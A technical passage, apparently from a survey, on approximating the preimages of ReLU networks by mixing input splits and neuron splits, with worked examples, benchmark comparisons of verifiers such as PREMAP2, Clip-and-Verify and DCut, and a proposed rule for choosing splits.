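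The solver bounds each region separately, and the resulting polytope is valid for that region whichever splits produced it. In an under-approximation, every polytope lies inside the preimage, so their union does too. In an over-approximation, every input in the preimage belongs to some leaf, and that leaf's polytope contains it.

Bounds remain valid after further splits of either kind, because each new region is a subset of the old one. The solver can therefore start from the old bounds and recompute only those that are likely to improve.

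A mixed run is less certain to reach the exact preimage, because it may never finish if it keeps splitting the input. Forcing a ReLU split after a set number of consecutive input splits in a branch avoids this.

### What a mixed region stores

A mixed region needs four kinds of data:

- the current limits of its box;
- the neurons fixed so far, their signs, and the linear functions lo and up that bound each one's pre-activation;
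- the limits l and u of the other neurons;
- its sampled points and estimated volume.

The polytope for a subproblem combines the box limits, the K output bounds and one linear inequality for each fixed neuron. With d inputs and m fixed neurons, it has at most 2d + K + m inequalities. For a neuron beyond the first layer, an under-approximation must use the cautious inequality, lo(x) ≥ 0 or up(x) ≤ 0, and treat the strip where lo(x) < 0 < up(x) separately.

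Splitting the input can shrink the region where the bounds do not determine the output's sign. For z = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1/2, with x and y between −1 and 1, this region has an area of 2.375 out of 4. Splitting at x = 0 and recomputing the bounds reduces the area to 1.25. Splitting both halves at y = 0 reduces it to zero, because z is linear in each quadrant.

If a region has fixed neurons, halving its box doesn't necessarily halve its volume the way it does in a tree with only input cuts. The solver can estimate the volume by sampling points uniformly from the current box and multiplying the box's volume by the share of points whose neuron signs match the fixed ones. Sampling from the original box would waste more points, since each midpoint cut halves the share that lands in the current box.

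### An example with eleven unstable neurons

Add ten neurons to the max(x, y) network:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x − t₁) + … + ReLU(x − t₁₀),

where x and y lie between 0 and 1 and the thresholds are 0.54, 0.58, and so on up to 0.90. The preimage of f ≤ 1/2 is still the square [0, 1/2] × [0, 1/2]. The new neurons return 0 when x ≤ 1/2, and for larger x the output already exceeds 1/2 without them. On the whole unit square, however, all ten are unstable, and so is the neuron that receives y − x.

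A cut at x = 1/2 turns all ten new neurons off in the left half. The right half meets the preimage only along an edge, so it needs no further work. In the left half, only y − x is still unstable, and splitting on it gives two polytopes:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, y − x ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1/2;
- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, y − x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1/2.

These two triangles make up the exact preimage. Other strategies do less well:

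| Strategy | Splits needed for the exact under-approximation |
|---|---|
| One input cut, then one neuron split | 2 |
| Input cuts only | never exact |
| Neuron splits only, with y − x last | 11 |
| Neuron splits only, with y − x first | 21 |
| Neuron splits that also shrink the input box | 2 at best |

Input cuts fail at the corner (1/2, 1/2), as they did in the original network.

With neuron splits alone, the solver has to turn off the ten new neurons one at a time, because it still computes the others' bounds over the whole square. If it splits on y − x first, it has to do this in both triangles. PREMAP's balance rule would choose that split first, since it divides the square exactly in half.

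Over-approximation is easier here. Either the cut at x = 1/2 or the split on y − x is enough to make it exact, because the lower bounds on f can use zero for all ten new neurons.

### Neuron splits that shrink the input box

The last row of the table shows what PREMAP2 does when it carries a neuron's sign back to the input box. If it splits on x − 0.54 first, the inactive side has x < 0.54, so the other nine new neurons are inactive there too. The split on y − x then completes the preimage. The order matters, because splitting on x − 0.90 first would shrink the box only to x < 0.90 and leave the other nine unstable.

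Carrying the sign back is less effective when the neurons depend on several inputs. Suppose the ten new neurons instead receive x + cy − (1/2 + c), with c = 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. A cut at x = 1/2 still turns them all off on the left. If the solver instead splits on the neuron with c = 0.1, the box on the side where that neuron is off shrinks only to x ≤ 0.6, which still allows the other nine to be active. The solver again needs eleven splits if it relies on the box alone.

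PREMAP2 has another way to avoid these splits. All the sampled points on the inactive side of the first split are also on the inactive side of the other nine neurons. Björklund and colleagues explain that one pass through the network detects all such one-sided splits, so the program can fix these neurons together before it computes new bounds. This gives PREMAP2 some of the benefit of splitting the input while it splits only on neurons.

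*Clip-and-Verify* also shrinks boxes during input splitting. Suppose a verifier has to prove g ≥ 0 and has a linear lower bound L on g. The property already holds wherever L ≥ 0, so the verifier only needs to check inputs where L < 0. It replaces the current box with the smallest box it can show contains those inputs.

The program shrinks each box to fit its unresolved inputs after each cut, when it can remove more. Suppose the unresolved inputs in the unit square are those with x + y > 1. The smallest box around them is the whole square, so shrinking it before a cut removes nothing. After a cut at x = 1/2, the unresolved inputs in the left half all have y > 1/2, so the program can discard the lower half of that box.

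*Clip-and-Verify* calls this relaxed clipping. Complete clipping also directly tightens the limits of selected neurons, as described earlier. The table compares both with α,β-CROWN on three sets of verification problems that use input splitting. Each cell gives the total time for the verified problems and the number of regions.

| Problem set | No clipping | Relaxed clipping after each cut | Complete clipping |
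|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (control systems) | 115 s, 142.3 million | 98 s, 66.4 million | 84 s, 5.3 million |
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | 281 s, 7.2 million | 150 s, 2.6 million | 169 s, 1.5 million |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 1,581 s, 4.4 million | 1,166 s, 2.3 million | 2,846 s, 2.1 million |

Complete clipping always produced the fewest regions, but it was the fastest method only on lsnc. On nn4sys, it halved the number of regions yet took 80 percent longer than running without clipping. Its advantage was greatest on harder problems. For one stability property of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days, while relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22.

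A preimage solver would have to adapt this idea by keeping the part where L ≥ 0 as a polytope instead of discarding it. It could also clip away inputs that certainly violate the output condition, using the bounds that normally produce an over-approximation. In the left half of the ten-neuron example, those bounds prove that every input in the preimage has y ≤ 1/2. Clipping the box to that limit and bounding it again would raise the under-approximation's coverage from 25 to 50 percent without another split. The extra bounds take time to compute, and *Clip-and-Verify* measures verification speed, so its results don't show how much coverage this would gain per second.

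### Cutting the input space along a neuron

Hjort and Rezine combine the two kinds of split differently. Their verifier, DCut, cuts the input space, but the cut follows the linear bounds of a chosen neuron instead of a coordinate. It works as follows:

1. Compute linear lower and upper bounds for every neuron.
2. Choose an unstable neuron, using a score based on its bounds and weights.
3. Form up to three regions: one where the lower bound is at least zero, one where the upper bound is at most zero, and one between them.
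4. For each region, rotate the coordinate axes so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and use linear programs to find the range of each new coordinate.
5. Bound the network in the new coordinates and again in the old ones, keeping the tightest limits found so far.

The linear programs contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they stay small even for large networks.

Hjort and Rezine demonstrate this on the original max(x, y) network by proving that the output never exceeds 1. The first bounds prove only that it is at most 3/2. Repeatedly halving the range of x towards 1 doesn't finish the proof, because the upper bound in the rightmost box stays above 1. After n cuts it is (2ⁿ + 2)/(2ⁿ + 1), which is about 1.001 after ten cuts.

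DCut instead cuts along y − x = 0 and uses coordinates proportional to y − x and x + y. On the side where y ≥ x, the first pass in these coordinates again gives an upper bound of 3/2, because the rotated box is larger than the triangle it encloses. But this pass also shows that the neuron is active, so a second pass in the original coordinates can simplify the output to y, which is at most 1. The same two passes work on the other side, so one cut is enough.

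Hjort and Rezine tested DCut on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each instance pairs one network with one safety property. They compared DCut with ReluVal, a verifier that cuts along coordinates, and ran both on a 16-core processor.

| Share of instances where DCut had | All properties | Property 1 (44 instances) | Property 3 (39 instances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer regions | 93.53% | 86.36% | 100% |
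| a lower average depth of verified regions | 45.82% | 22.72% | 87.17% |
| a shorter running time | 11.58% | not reported | not reported |

DCut sometimes verified far fewer regions than ReluVal. On one instance of property 1, DCut verified 17,532 regions and ReluVal 621,592. On one instance of property 3, the numbers were 64 and 33,000. The average depth improved less often, which Hjort and Rezine think may be because DCut settles easy regions early and leaves the hard ones for deeper cuts. They also suspect that their rule for choosing neurons sometimes leads to poor choices.

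DCut needed fewer regions but was usually slower because it solves linear programs. It finished 90.62 percent of the instances within ten seconds, averaging 0.69 seconds on those, and its longest run took 145.65 seconds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cuts, since DCut also uses a linear relaxation from another verifier, Neurify, and stores limits from earlier passes.

Hjort and Rezine prove that DCut is sound but can't guarantee that it terminates. They suggest using faster methods for most problems and DCut for those where the relationship between inputs matters most.

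This experiment tests verification, so it doesn't measure coverage. Still, the cuts suit preimage approximation because they divide polytopes into polytopes. A preimage solver can store each cut as a linear inequality, so it wouldn't need the rotated box to describe its result. It would need the rotation, or a method such as complete clipping, only to tighten the bounds on other neurons.

### Verifiers that accept both kinds of split

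The idea of mixing splits already exists in verification. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that a verifier can choose either an input split or a ReLU split at every step. The neuron-splitting algorithm in *Clip-and-Verify* also allows an input split at the same step, although the paper's experiments use only one kind of split for each set of problems.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier that uses both kinds of split in one run. CLIPPER analyses systems in which a neural network repeatedly controls a physical process, and checks that every trajectory reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states. It joins all the time steps into one graph, relaxes the ReLUs as usual, and encloses the nonlinear physics between linear bounds.

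At each split, CLIPPER can fix a neuron's sign or cut the range of one coordinate of the system's state. Cutting a coordinate's range tightens all the physics bounds that depend on it. Each region therefore stores a box of inputs, the limits added to later states, the relaxed physics bounds and the constraints on split neurons. Only a cut on the starting state or on a disturbance is an ordinary input split. A limit on a later state resembles a neuron split, because it constrains a quantity that the system computes from the inputs.

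Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier verifiers for such systems. CLIPPER shows that a solver can store and bound mixed regions in practice, but it is designed to prove that a system is safe, which doesn't require maximising the volume of a preimage.

### A proposed rule for choosing the split

A preimage solver for ReLU networks could choose the split expected to add the most coverage per second. The rule proposed below combines parts of existing methods, but none of the works discussed here tests it as a whole.

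Let V be the estimated volume of the region's current polytope, V₁ and V₂ the estimated volumes of the two new polytopes, and t the expected time for the split. For an under-approximation, the score of a candidate is

(V₁ + V₂ − V) / t.

For an over-approximation, the solver reverses the sign of the numerator. Within a run, the preimage's volume is the same for every candidate, so ranking by volume per second is equivalent to ranking by coverage per second. The solver would apply the rule in five steps:

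1. **List the candidates.** Include every input if there are only a few, and the best four or so neurons according to a fast score such as PREMAP2's.
2. **Compute trial bounds for both parts of each candidate split,** without tuning the slopes α.
3. **Estimate the gain in volume,** using the same sampled points for all candidates. If every gain is zero, use the smoothed volume.
4. **Divide by the expected time,** taken from recent splits of the same kind.
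5. **Make the best split** and tune the bounds only for its two parts.

Verifiers already use trial bounds to choose which neurons to split. *Beta-CROWN* describes filtered smart branching, which uses a fast score to select a few promising neurons, computes bounds for each, and keeps the one that improves the result most. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats this as a special case of a more general approach that simulates splits before choosing one.

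A shortlist is necessary because a large network has far more neurons than inputs, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* points out. For the same reason, a random selection from all the candidates would rarely include an input.

The ten-neuron example shows how the proposed rule would work. The table gives the under-approximation's total coverage after each candidate split, calculated exactly rather than estimated from samples.

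| Candidate | First split, on the whole square | Second split, on the left half |
|---|---|---|
| Cut x at its midpoint | 25% | 43% |
| Cut y at its midpoint | 5% | 50% |
| Split on y − x | 17% | 100% |
| Split on x − 0.54 | 0% | already stable |

If all splits take the same time, the rule cuts x first and then splits on y − x, which is the two-step solution above. If splitting on y − x took half as long as an input cut, the rule would start with that neuron, because 17 percent in half the time is a higher rate than 25 percent in the full time. Both triangles would then need to be split again, so choosing the highest immediate rate doesn't always give the shortest run.

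The zero for x − 0.54 shows another weakness. Splitting on this neuron adds no coverage by itself, but the step is necessary when the solver splits only on neurons. If the solver used the neuron's sign to tighten the input box, the same split would give 20 percent. The trial bounds should therefore include any tightening the solver performs after a real split.

### What the choice costs

The trial bounds could take up most of the running time. With eight inputs and four shortlisted neurons, the solver bounds 24 parts before each split, compared with 16 for PREMAP's greedy choice of input.

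In the narrow-box Lunarlander test by Zhang and colleagues, ReLU splitting finished in 14.2 seconds, while input splitting took 0.97 seconds per polytope. At that rate, a mixed run would be faster than ReLU splitting only if it reached the target with 14 polytopes or fewer.

A solver could reduce this overhead by testing both kinds of split on only some regions, such as one in ten, and using the better kind for each tested region's subregions. It could also stop testing input splits when none has been the better choice for some time.

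Storing bounds for each region also takes memory. For the 28,800 neurons in the first layer of Björklund and colleagues' convolutional network, l and u take about 0.23 megabytes per region with four-byte numbers. Storing both linear bounds for each neuron, as functions of the 108 inputs in a 6 × 6 colour patch, would take about 25 megabytes per region, or 25 gigabytes for a thousand regions. Regions should therefore share their parents' bounds and store only those that have changed.

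GPUs are most efficient when they perform the same operations on many regions at once, but in a mixed run the regions have different boxes and different numbers of fixed neurons. The solver can still process them together by giving every region a list of β multipliers of the same length and setting the unused ones to zero, which keeps the bounds valid. The unused multipliers waste some computation, especially when a few regions have many fixed neurons and most have none. Grouping regions with similar numbers of fixed neurons would reduce this waste but might delay regions with higher priority.
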